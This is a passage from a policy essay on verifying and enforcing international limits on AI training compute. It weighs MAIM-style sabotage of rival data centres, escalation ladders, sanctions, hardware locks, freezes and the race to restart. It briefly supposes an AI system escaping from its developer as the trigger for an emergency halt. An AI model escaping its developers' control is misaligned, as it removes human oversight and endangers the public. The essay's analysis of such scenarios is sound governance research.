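Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States stopped sharing much of its own data but stayed within the limits. American satellites could still watch missile bases and submarines, though they could not count the warheads on a missile. In early 2025, the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had not gone far beyond it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

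NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually slow to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The New START case only partly supports this. The United States declared Russia in violation within six months of the refusal and later withheld data in response, but it kept observing the treaty's limits. This was reasonable because a few extra Russian warheads would not have threatened the United States' ability to retaliate.

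The loss of inspections did not cause a nuclear crisis, but a similar loss might be more dangerous under a compute limit. Satellites can monitor a missile base without inspectors, but they cannot show whether a data centre has switched to training, and a breakout might succeed within six months.

Expelling inspectors could act as an alarm, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a crisis a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating. A cheating state would expel inspectors 80 percent of the time, and an innocent one would do so 40 percent of the time to protect its military secrets. If the rival expels the inspectors, the government's estimate should rise to 33 percent. The increase is modest because innocent states often expel inspectors too.

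The government has also lost its warning system, which is the greater danger. In the earlier illustration, losing timely warning lowered the threshold for acting first from 89 to 33 percent. The government was well below the threshold before the inspectors were expelled and is now right at it, mostly because the threshold has fallen.

The inspected state may also be alarmed if inspectors leave on its rival's orders. In December 1998, United Nations inspectors left Iraq hours before American and British aircraft began to bomb it. If Washington recalled its inspectors from Chinese data centres during a standoff over Taiwan, it might only be worried about their safety, but Beijing could reasonably prepare for an attack.

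A treaty could reduce both dangers by setting out what happens to monitoring in a crisis. For example, it might allow either side to suspend visits for 30 days if both sides' inspectors left at the same time and sealed devices kept running. The inspected state could also shut down part of a large site so that satellites could detect it cooling. These arrangements would help only if the armed forces were willing to leave the devices on when they expected to fight, so negotiators would need to consult the armed forces before agreeing on what the devices could record.

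## Sabotage and strikes as ways to enforce a limit

A government that discovers a breakout too late to catch up might try to stop it by force. The MIRI draft allows for this, and under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) states would make the same threat without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any AI project that might give a rival control over everyone else, and that fear of sabotage will discourage such projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

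### How MAIM would work

In their account, a state fears that a rival seeking superintelligence might succeed and use it to dominate other countries, or might lose control of it. Either outcome could threaten the state's survival, so the state would act before the rival finished the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They estimate that a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and that the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars, yet spies and hackers could still get in.

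The threatened state could escalate its response in steps. It would start with espionage and could move up to covert sabotage, which slows a project without revealing who is responsible. Next would come cyberattacks that the victim would certainly notice, and then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. According to the proposal, physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

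"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments should explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something bigger. They should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and keep AI chips away from reckless regimes. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

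Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and that states would break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are more open to agreements. They think mutual threats could give rivals a reason to accept inspections, and later limits, because each side would have a way to stop the other from cheating.

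### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a government threatens to make the forbidden project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Threatening nuclear retaliation is deterrence by punishment, because the punishment comes after the attack.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine the conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM meets few of them. The table draws mainly on their comparison.

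| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | No agreed level of AI development |
| Visible violation | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight | A dangerous project may look like ordinary AI work |
| Known attacker | The launch site usually reveals the attacker | A saboteur may remain hidden |
| Assured retaliation | Submarines survive a first strike | States must act before the project succeeds |
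| Likely success | A few warheads can destroy a city | Sabotage may cause only a delay |

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say it is a mistake to judge it by the standards of retaliation, because a state can disable a threatening project without having been attacked, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

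Sabotage without further punishment has to work nearly every time if the prize is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 10 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 1. If sabotage stops the attempt with probability *s*, the state can expect 10(1 − *s*) − 1 from trying and nothing from holding back. It will try unless sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. If the saboteur could also impose a punishment of 5 after each failed attempt, sabotage would only have to work more than 60 percent of the time.

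An agreement could have the same effect as the punishment. If the state gained 3 from an agreement and would lose that gain by cheating, a 60 percent chance of sabotage would again be enough to deter it. Sabotage therefore deters a state more effectively when the state has something to lose. This is a reason to combine sabotage with a limit that both sides value, and to make the limit valuable enough that nobody needs sabotage.

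### Objections to MAIM and the replies

#### Can sabotage stop a project?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. They also question why the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project for fear of sabotage loses about as much as one that goes ahead and is sabotaged.

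Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a capable state could disrupt frontier AI, because it depends on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and its security is weak. They add that the threat of disruption would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Such a state might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, and it would have to spend time and money on protection. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know what it intended.

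David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, makes an argument similar to RAND's in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. He expects sabotage to delay AI projects without ending them, since developers can go back to saved copies of a model and rebuild. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly and both continue more slowly, but sabotage has not yet halted AI development in any of them. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players are not risking a real war, but the results fit RAND's view better than Hendrycks and Khoja's.

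Under a compute limit, sabotage that only delays a breakout might be enough. If it set the breakout back by three months, the complying state would have three more months to restart its own training. But the complying state could hardly rely on this, because the cheating state might retaliate in that time.

#### Would anyone see the danger in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can see chips and data centres, but that these are a poor guide to progress if a breakthrough comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a capable model developed with relatively little infrastructure. Progress might also be too fast to observe, or spread among too many laboratories. Spying to watch for danger also looks much like spying to steal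 technology, so it could raise tensions.

Arnold writes that American officials could make either of two mistakes. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an advanced AI project, and respond with sabotage. Or they might overlook a new model design and do nothing while China took the lead. A government that feared the second mistake enough would attack on weak evidence, and its rival would know this.

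Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. They are right on the first point, since states were spying on each other's technology long before MAIM. But a government that prepares sabotage in advance can act on a mistake much faster than one starting from nothing. The RAND critics fear that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

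Inspections would reduce the risk of both mistakes, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis points out that this proposal is circular, because a state that cannot see its rival's project does not know when to carry out the threat. To get inspections, it might have to threaten something else, such as the rival's economy, and the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail.

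#### Would a rival believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney think the victim's power to retaliate could deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States left open nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack. A Chinese leader considering a cyberattack on American data centres would have to take that seriously. Wildeford and Delaney add that gradual progress gives a threatened state no obvious moment to act, because each new model is only a little more capable than the last and the state can always wait for the next one.

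Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without precise red lines. They cite the same American policy, noting that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be before the United States used nuclear weapons. States could start with a rough line around fully automated AI research and make it clearer through continuing talks. If talks failed, small acts of sabotage would show where the line was.

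The example supports both sides, because a vague nuclear threat that protects the power grid may protect data centres too. Small acts of sabotage are also an unreliable way to send a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues value covert sabotage partly because the victim may mistake it for a fault, which minimises diplomatic trouble, but a victim that makes this mistake receives no warning. If the saboteur admits what it did, the warning is clear, but the victim's government comes under pressure to respond.

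#### How long could it last?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will give states time to build trust and verification before anyone develops superintelligence, and they do not want it to last for decades. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race to AGI, also regard this kind of deterrence as temporary and argue that, like racing, it risks escalation. Training that needs fewer chips, or can run at many small sites, would leave less for a saboteur to hit. A government that expected to lose its ability to sabotage in two years would then have a reason to use it now, which is the preventive motive that MAIM is meant to control.

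### How likely a preventive attack is

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. He gives a further 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold.

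The total depends on treating the three steps as largely independent, though Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but the danger deserves attention even from someone who doubts MAIM, because the estimated chance of serious sabotage is 42 percent, and in two-fifths of those cases the United States would refuse to back down.

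In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND identify the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely. They see much less danger of one than Hendrycks and colleagues do. The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This is a problem for supporters of a compute limit, because persuading leaders to accept one requires convincing them that AI could transform the balance of power, and leaders who believe that may also find sabotage more tempting.

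Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. During a border conflict in 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack Chinese nuclear sites, but they too held back. States have bombed nuclear programmes to prevent weapons production only in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. This record suggests that the United States and China would be very reluctant to strike each other's data centres. It is weaker evidence about covert sabotage, which is easier to attempt and to deny. American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have used the Stuxnet computer worm against Iran's centrifuges years before anyone bombed them.

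### What a compute cap changes

A compute cap, set as a number of calculations, would give states a much clearer red line than fully automated research. AI already does some of the work of AI researchers, and its share can grow without any obvious threshold. Abecassis recommends moving the line in this direction, towards the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other states can observe more easily and which come well before a dangerous model exists.

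A lower cap makes the first violation less dangerous, which weakens the threat of an attack. It is hard to believe that Washington would risk war with a nuclear power over a training run at twice the MIRI draft's cap, which would still be smaller than DeepSeek-R1's. China could then exceed the cap by a little more each time without an attack ever seeming proportionate. The threat would be most believable against a run far above the cap, but a government would try hardest to hide such a run.

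A saboteur also has to find the right target. Inspectors might learn from an informant that a prohibited run was under way without learning where. If the complying state attacked the large sites it already knew about, the attack would be much bigger than the violation. It would destroy capacity that the agreement allowed and might miss the prohibited run altogether.

A cap on training compute may make it easier for a government to justify attacking a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people consider AI training a normal activity and missile strikes on data centres an outrage. If a treaty set the cap, a prohibited training run would breach it, and an attacker could claim to be enforcing the law. In 2003, the American and British governments argued that Iraq's breaches of its disarmament obligations revived an earlier United Nations authorisation to use force. Many international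 lawyers rejected the argument, but it helped the two governments present the invasion as enforcement.

Hendrycks and Khoja would welcome some of this change. They think a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that disrupting one can be self-defence. They expect international norms to come to accept this view. A cap might bring that acceptance sooner, including for governments looking for an excuse to attack for other reasons.

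The treaty could say that a violation does not by itself permit the use of force. The United Nations Charter already forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which the United States and China can each veto. An explicit clause would still be useful because it would stop either side from claiming that the other had consented to an attack by signing. The MIRI draft instead includes disruption among its enforcement measures.

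A cap probably makes sabotage less likely while both sides believe it is working, since neither has a threatening project to attack. After a suspected violation, the cap may make sabotage more likely than in an open race, where nobody would be surprised that a rival was training a larger model.

#### Vulnerable data centres and the ability to restart

The threat of sabotage can also weaken a complying state's threat to restart training if another state breaks the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to remain vulnerable so that nobody can safely bid for dominance, but the complying state needs working data centres to restart. If a cheating state could sabotage them on the day it broke the limit, the complying state might never catch up. That risk might lead the complying state to attack first when it suspected cheating.

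Delaney mentions another conflict. Someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might recommend that American companies not adopt the strictest security, so that China could see what they were doing and would have less need for missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier for China to copy American AI, which would shorten the catch-up time in Gan's model.

### A suspected violation during a standoff

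In a hypothetical crisis, a compute cap has been in force for two years when China blockades Taiwan. Beijing sends the American inspectors home, citing military secrecy. Four days later, American intelligence reports unusual activity at a large Chinese data centre. As in the earlier illustration, analysts put the chance of a prohibited training run at 80 percent, compared with 25 percent for the same report in calm times.

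The president could wait, restart American training or order a covert cyberattack on the site. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful breakout would do 20 units of harm to the United States and a war would do 100. Restarting training would halve the harm from a breakout, and the cyberattack would have a 60 percent chance of preventing one.

| | Calm times | Standoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival is cheating | 25% | 80% |
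| Expected loss from waiting | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Expected loss after a restart | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Expected loss after sabotage, leaving out war | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Added risk of war that would make sabotage worse than waiting | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Added risk of war that would make sabotage worse than a restart | 0.5% | 1.6% |

If the president believes the only options are sabotage and waiting, sabotage looks worthwhile in the standoff unless it adds more than about a 10 percent risk of war. If a restart is also possible, sabotage is not worthwhile even if it adds only a 2 percent risk. The ability to restart therefore does more to prevent an attack than any change in the evidence. The table leaves out the chance of destroying a sound agreement by mistake, which counts against both a restart and sabotage.

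The risk of war would also be much higher in the standoff than in calm times. Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion might conclude that the Americans were trying to enforce the cap. But if the same data centre was used to process satellite images or plan supplies for the blockade, the intrusion would look like an attack on their forces. Russia disrupted a satellite communications network used by Ukraine's armed forces about an hour before it invaded in February 2022, so Chinese officers would have good reason to expect an armed attack to follow.

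Even espionage could look like preparation for war, because a hacker who can read a system may also be able to disable it. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to networks running American infrastructure and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. American officials drew that conclusion in peacetime, and Chinese officials would probably draw the same one about intrusions into their own networks during a blockade.

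The ladder of responses is meant to prevent such misunderstandings. Under MAIM, both governments would have agreed in calm times that a limited cyberattack on an AI project did not mean war. But in a crisis, an attacker planning a real war would have a strong reason to make its first move look like a limited cyberattack, and the defender would know this.

Washington could tell Beijing that it had disabled one site because of a suspected breakout and planned nothing more. But Beijing would then have proof of who attacked it, and the message might still be a trick. Chinese officials could avoid retaliating if they said nothing in public, but once the news was out, they would find it much harder to let an American attack on Chinese soil go unanswered.

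Delaney raises the possibility that fighting is already under way. If the two countries were at war over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less extraordinary, so leaders might order them more readily and would hardly need the cap as a justification. Each side would attack the other's data centres because those centres were useful in the war, and a return to the limit afterwards would be unlikely.

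The roles could also be reversed. Private companies own most American data centres, and Chinese leaders might suspect Washington of hiding a military project in one. If China were behind, it would also be less able to respond by restarting its own training. A country in that position has a stronger motive for sabotage, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China because Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

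### Enforcement without force

Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their case when they say that states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms-control treaties without threatening to bomb each other's missile factories. If one side cheated, the other could leave and build the same weapons. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and withdrew in 2019. The treaty ended, but the two countries did not go to war over it.

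A compute limit could have several non-violent means of enforcement.

| Response | How soon it might work | Can it be reversed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months or years | Yes | Too slow for a quick breakout |
| Matching restart | Weeks to start, months to catch up | Partly | Brings back the race |
| Hardware lock | Days or weeks | Yes | Covers only chips fitted with it |
| Sabotage | Immediately, if it works | Only by repair | The victim may see it as war |

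#### Sanctions

Economic penalties raise the cost of cheating without anyone entering the rival's territory. They work best if states agree on them beforehand. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a participant could restore United Nations sanctions after 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

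China would be much harder to punish than Iran. Its economy is far larger, and it showed in 2025 that it could answer trade pressure by restricting rare earth exports. The United States has also used up much of its best leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. Washington could recover that leverage by relaxing chip controls as part of an agreement and restoring them after a violation. This would make the deal more valuable to Beijing, but opponents in Washington would object that China could keep the chips it had already bought.

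Thirty days is also too long if leaders have three weeks to respond. Sanctions are better suited to small violations, or to punishing a cheat after a faster response has closed the gap.

#### Matching restarts

A complying state can respond to another state's prohibited training by training a model of its own. This does not require finding the hidden site and harms nobody in the other country. If the alarm turns out to be false, the state can stop training and destroy the new model under inspection, which is easier than reversing an attack on a data centre.

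If both countries return to full speed after a violation, the danger that led them to accept a limit returns too. A response no larger than the violation would be safer, but that requires some idea of how large the violation was. The right to restart also reassures a state only if it can catch up. That right may be worth little to a follower, so an agreement might have to offer it something more, such as access to the leader's safety research or extra compute after a proven violation.

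#### Jointly held hardware locks

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "joint off-switches" as a more orderly form of sabotage. AI chips could need a regularly renewed digital licence, approved by both countries, to keep working at full strength. If one country broke the cap, the other could refuse to approve the next licence, which would stop the chips from training without a missile strike or cyberattack. The two countries could turn the chips back on after settling the dispute.

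If each licence lasted 30 days and a dispute began at a random moment, the chips would keep running for another 15 days on average. A one-day licence would stop a cheating country sooner, but a broken connection could then shut down the data centres of a country that was complying. In a crisis, that country might mistake the failure for an attack.

Few governments would let a rival switch off chips that ran their hospitals, banks or armed forces, so the lock would have to block only large training runs or apply only to dedicated training sites. Hendrycks and colleagues say that chipmakers could add some of the necessary features to existing chips through software updates. A government would still need to be sure that its rival had no secret way around the lock, and hidden chips without the lock would keep running. A complying state would also need a quick way to unlock its own chips after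 a breakout.

#### Pledges and resilience

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines such promises with better intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI and stronger protection against attacks and accidents. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to discourage attacks by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

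Parts of both proposals could make a compute limit safer, though neither is a plan for one. A state confident that its data centres would survive could wait longer before reacting to an alarm. If it had also promised not to attack its rival's data centres, the rival would have less reason to hide them.

Some kinds of protection would make a limit harder to verify. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI system, which would protect them from missiles but also make them harder for inspectors to find. Under a limit, it would be better to strengthen declared sites, give them backup power and keep replacement parts nearby. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that a fortified data centre is what a state would build before a bid for dominance. The objection is weaker if inspectors are already inside the data centre.

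## Entering a freeze, reducing in stages and restarting

Spare parts and backup power would help a complying state respond to a breakout, but they would also help it resume training on the day a limit expired. Its rival would know this from the start. What governments expect to happen when a limit ends therefore affects how they behave during it, and even before it starts.

### The rush before the start date

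If two governments announce that a pause will begin in six months, developers in both countries will try to finish as much training as they can before then. A company whose model isn't ready when a five-year pause begins may be behind for five years, whereas releasing a model three months late in an open race would leave it behind for about three months. A developer that had planned a 10²⁶ FLOP run for the following year would therefore have good reason to bring it forward. It could finish in 60 days instead of 90 by using 48,000 H100s instead of 32,000, but it would have less time to check whether the model was safe.

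The nuclear powers sped up their nuclear tests in 1958, just before suspending them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 116 devices that year, about twice as many as the year before. The United States carried out 37 of its tests in the last seven weeks before its deadline.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes countries declaring their compute and temporarily stopping all new training runs before the long negotiations over a lasting agreement. This would leave developers little time to rush through training runs before the freeze, but a leading country content with its position could drag out the talks. Governments could instead set a later start date but apply the freeze to training from the day of the announcement, so that nobody could legally use a model trained in the rush. Inspectors would then need records of when each run began, and developers might alter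 them.

### Disputed baselines

Governments also have to agree on how many chips each side has at the start, and the rule for reductions affects how many they want to declare. If each side must halve its chips, a state that increases its stock from 100 units to 120 before the count may keep 60 instead of 50. If both must come down to the same ceiling, a state gains nothing by buying more chips, but it has a reason to declare fewer than it owns and hide the rest.

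Outsiders disagree about how many chips governments might fail to track down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 unaccounted for, based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the number to be about a million. The difference, about 700,000 chips, is enough to complete more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in 90 days.

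A dispute over a baseline can last for years. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. One obstacle was that NATO counted over 150,000 more Warsaw Pact soldiers there than the Warsaw Pact admitted.

Chips should be easier to count than soldiers. The United Nations lists the amount and location of compute among the things governments can verify now or soon. Governments could also start by declaring provisional figures, with six months to correct them without penalty. A state that found chips in a forgotten warehouse would then have less reason to hide them for fear of an accusation.

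### A halt adopted in an emergency

Governments might not have six months. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a halt that begins because an AI system has become an immediate danger, for example by escaping from its developer. In their three-stage response, governments first deal with the emergency, then pause for months or years while they build the institutions for the third stage, a moratorium that could last decades. They expect that the infrastructure for a long halt will not be ready when the short one starts.

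They leave open whether the United States or other countries should halt first, or whether all should stop together. An American halt would involve a sacrifice, making it a credible signal that Washington took the danger seriously, and it could begin without a treaty. Scher and colleagues think it might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan allows twelve months in his main example.

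Halting together is dangerous because inspectors would have had no time to get in, so neither government could check whether the other had stopped. In the earlier illustration, a government without timely warning had reason to act first on much weaker suspicion. An emergency halt would begin without that warning, when both governments were already frightened.

A short halt limits what a country can gain by cheating. Suppose that one country leads another by six months, both agree to stop training for 60 days, and one secretly continues. If the leader cheats, its lead grows to eight months. If the follower cheats, it is still about four months behind when the leader resumes. The country that complied would be worse off, but it would not have lost the race. The two governments could agree to renew the halt for another 60 days only if inspectors had gained access by then. This approach would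 work poorly if the two countries were nearly level, or if AI was about to speed up its own development so much that two months of progress mattered more than the previous year's.

Barnett and Scher suggest looking for the simplest checks that would be useful with little access, such as power monitoring and restrictions on the connections between chips. Governments could also prepare before an emergency by exchanging digital fingerprints of their chip inventories, which would reveal almost nothing about the inventories themselves. If a halt began and a government handed over its full inventory, the rival could compare it with the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it since the exchange.

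### Why inspection has to grow as limits tighten

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, proposed in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) increasing inspection as disarmament proceeds. While both sides keep large arsenals, a few hidden weapons make little difference, so the first cuts need little inspection. As the arsenals shrink, the same hidden weapons matter more, so inspectors have to search more thoroughly.

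| Permitted units | Hidden reserve | Reserve as a share of the permitted amount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |

The state with the reserve hid 5 units at the start and only had to keep them hidden through the last row. A baseline error that seemed too small to argue about could therefore determine whether the final stage is safe.

American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about what inspectors could check when they drew up principles for general disarmament in 1961. The United States wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept. The Soviet Union would let them watch the destruction of weapons but regarded inspection of the remaining ones as spying. Watching a state destroy 90 of 100 declared units would not reveal another 5 that it never declared.

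As a compromise, the legal scholar Louis Sohn proposed that each country divide its territory into zones and that its rival choose more of them to open to inspectors at each stage. With ten zones opened one at a time, inspectors who always recognised a hidden data centre would have a 10 percent chance of finding it at the first stage and a 50 percent chance by the fifth. The scheme suits large data centres, which stay in place, better than chips in crates, which the owner could move into a zone that inspectors had already searched.

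With compute, verification can also become harder as the total grows. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an example. If 100,000 hidden chips would be dangerous, inspectors can miss no more than 0.5 percent of the chips in a world with 20 million, and no more than 0.05 percent in a world with 200 million. Wiesner's reasoning applies when a hidden reserve is dangerous because of its size compared with the other side's forces, while the argument from Plan A applies when a certain amount of compute is dangerous whatever anyone else has.

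If a staged reduction lowered the compute cap but let the number of chips keep growing, inspectors would have to look for smaller runs, which are harder to detect, among more chips. Limiting the number of chips as well would at least give inspectors fewer to search.

In his foreword to the same collection, Wiesner argued that nations should try well-studied measures without first solving all of these problems or demanding a plan for every later step. For compute, this supports starting with modest limits that existing inspections can enforce, and tightening them only when the inspections have improved.

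### Equal percentage cuts and equal ceilings

Rivals that start at different levels will disagree about what a fair reduction is. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the laggard has 40.

| Rule | Leader | Laggard | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit yet | 100 | 40 | 60 units, or 2.5 times |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 20 | 30 units, or 2.5 times |
| Both cut by 90% | 10 | 4 | 6 units, or 2.5 times |
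| Ceiling of 60 for each | 60 | 40, rising to 60 | 20 units, falling to none |
| Ceiling of 40 for each | 40 | 40 | None |

Equal percentage cuts preserve the ratio between the two sides' compute, so the leader keeps its lead. If quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, a leader with 2.5 times as much compute does research about 1.6 times as fast at every stage of the reduction. The laggard might still accept if it expected the gap to widen without a deal, or if it received something else in return.

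An equal ceiling doesn't require the laggard to cut anything until the ceiling falls below 40, and a ceiling of 60 would even let the laggard expand. The laggard would like this, but the leader would lose its lead under the treaty. States that were ahead have sometimes accepted such terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required both sides to eliminate these missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. But the Soviet Union kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so it was not giving up equality in what it cared about most.

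A cap on the compute used to train any one model would set the same ceiling for each country, but their stocks of chips could remain unequal. The leader could train more permitted models at once and serve more users, and it would have more chips ready if the limit collapsed. A negotiator could offer the laggard an equal cap while letting the leader keep its larger stock, but Beijing might not consider that equality.

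In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought interprets Plan A as moving the United States from 80 percent of compute to 35 percent in 2040, and China from 8 percent to 20 percent. If the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win a race than it is today. Forethought would prefer a version that kept the existing balance, which would be easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

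Under either rule, hidden reserves matter more when stocks are small. After equal cuts of 90 percent, a laggard that had hidden 5 units would have 9 against the leader's 10, while a leader that had hidden 5 would have 15 against the laggard's 4. Both sides therefore have the most reason to refuse the last cuts, even if they were satisfied with the earlier ones.

### The race to restart

Schelling doubted that complete disarmament would end the danger of a first strike. In a 1962 article on deterrence in a disarmed world, he argued that people would still know how to make the weapons, so a government's safety would depend on how much a rival could gain by rearming first. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) asked what governments without nuclear weapons would do if a major war seemed likely. Each would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and would hurry to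 rearm too. The first to build a few bombs could use them to destroy its rivals' weapons programmes or to demand surrender.

Schelling wrote that in a world without nuclear weapons, governments would have plans to rebuild them quickly and targets already chosen for attack, and every crisis would be a nuclear crisis. He treated a state's ability to build weapons as a matter of degree, measured by how many it could produce and how soon. The United States had needed about five years to make its first two bombs, but he thought India might by then need only weeks.

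By that schedule, idle chips are close to finished weapons, because a developer with its staff, data and power supply in place could resume training within days. But a new training run takes weeks or months to produce anything useful, while a bomb is useful on the day it is finished. In a two-week standoff, 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of a 10²⁶ run, so a government that restarted on the first day would not have its new model by the end.

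The comparison with weapons is closer if developers stopped partway through their training runs. A model that needed only three more days of training when the pause began is like a bomb missing one part. An agreement could require developers to delete partly trained models or seal them under joint inspection, but it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

It would also be closer after years of building data centres. Forethought calculates that under Plan A, world compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. Using that estimate, Forethought finds that a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. Gan's more cautious assumption about research speed would still cut the year to about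 five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. If either estimate is roughly right, a restart could decide a crisis that lasted two weeks, and Schelling's argument would apply almost unchanged.

Bollfrass (2009) replied to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that the argument depends on nuclear weapons seeming so powerful that no government could resist them in a crisis. Applied to AI, the argument likewise depends on how powerful AI seems. Leaders might race for a better model during a blockade if they thought it would bring victory, but they would have little reason to if they expected only a modest military advantage.

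Schelling mentioned a possible way out, in which the rivals would rearm together up to a small deterrent force, under the inspections they had already set up for disarmament. A compute agreement could include a similar plan. If either government wanted to end the limit, both would raise the cap in the same steps, for example tenfold every six months, with inspectors still in place. Neither would get a head start, and each would have time to see what the other was doing.

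### Idle, reassigned or dismantled chips

The speed of a restart depends on what happens to the chips that developers no longer use for training.

| What happens to the chips | Time to resume training | What a rival might notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | Days | Power use rises from almost nothing | Either side can restart quickly |
| They serve civilian users under monitoring | Days or weeks | Customers lose service | Training may look like ordinary use |
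| The owner dismantles them | Many months | New chips and new buildings | A hidden reserve may be decisive |

Idle chips are the easiest to monitor. There would be no innocent reason for a sealed hall of 32,000 H100s to draw 45 megawatts, so a simple power meter would give few false alarms. But the chips would earn nothing while idle. At $30,000 each, they would be worth almost a billion dollars, and their owners would press the government for permission to use them.

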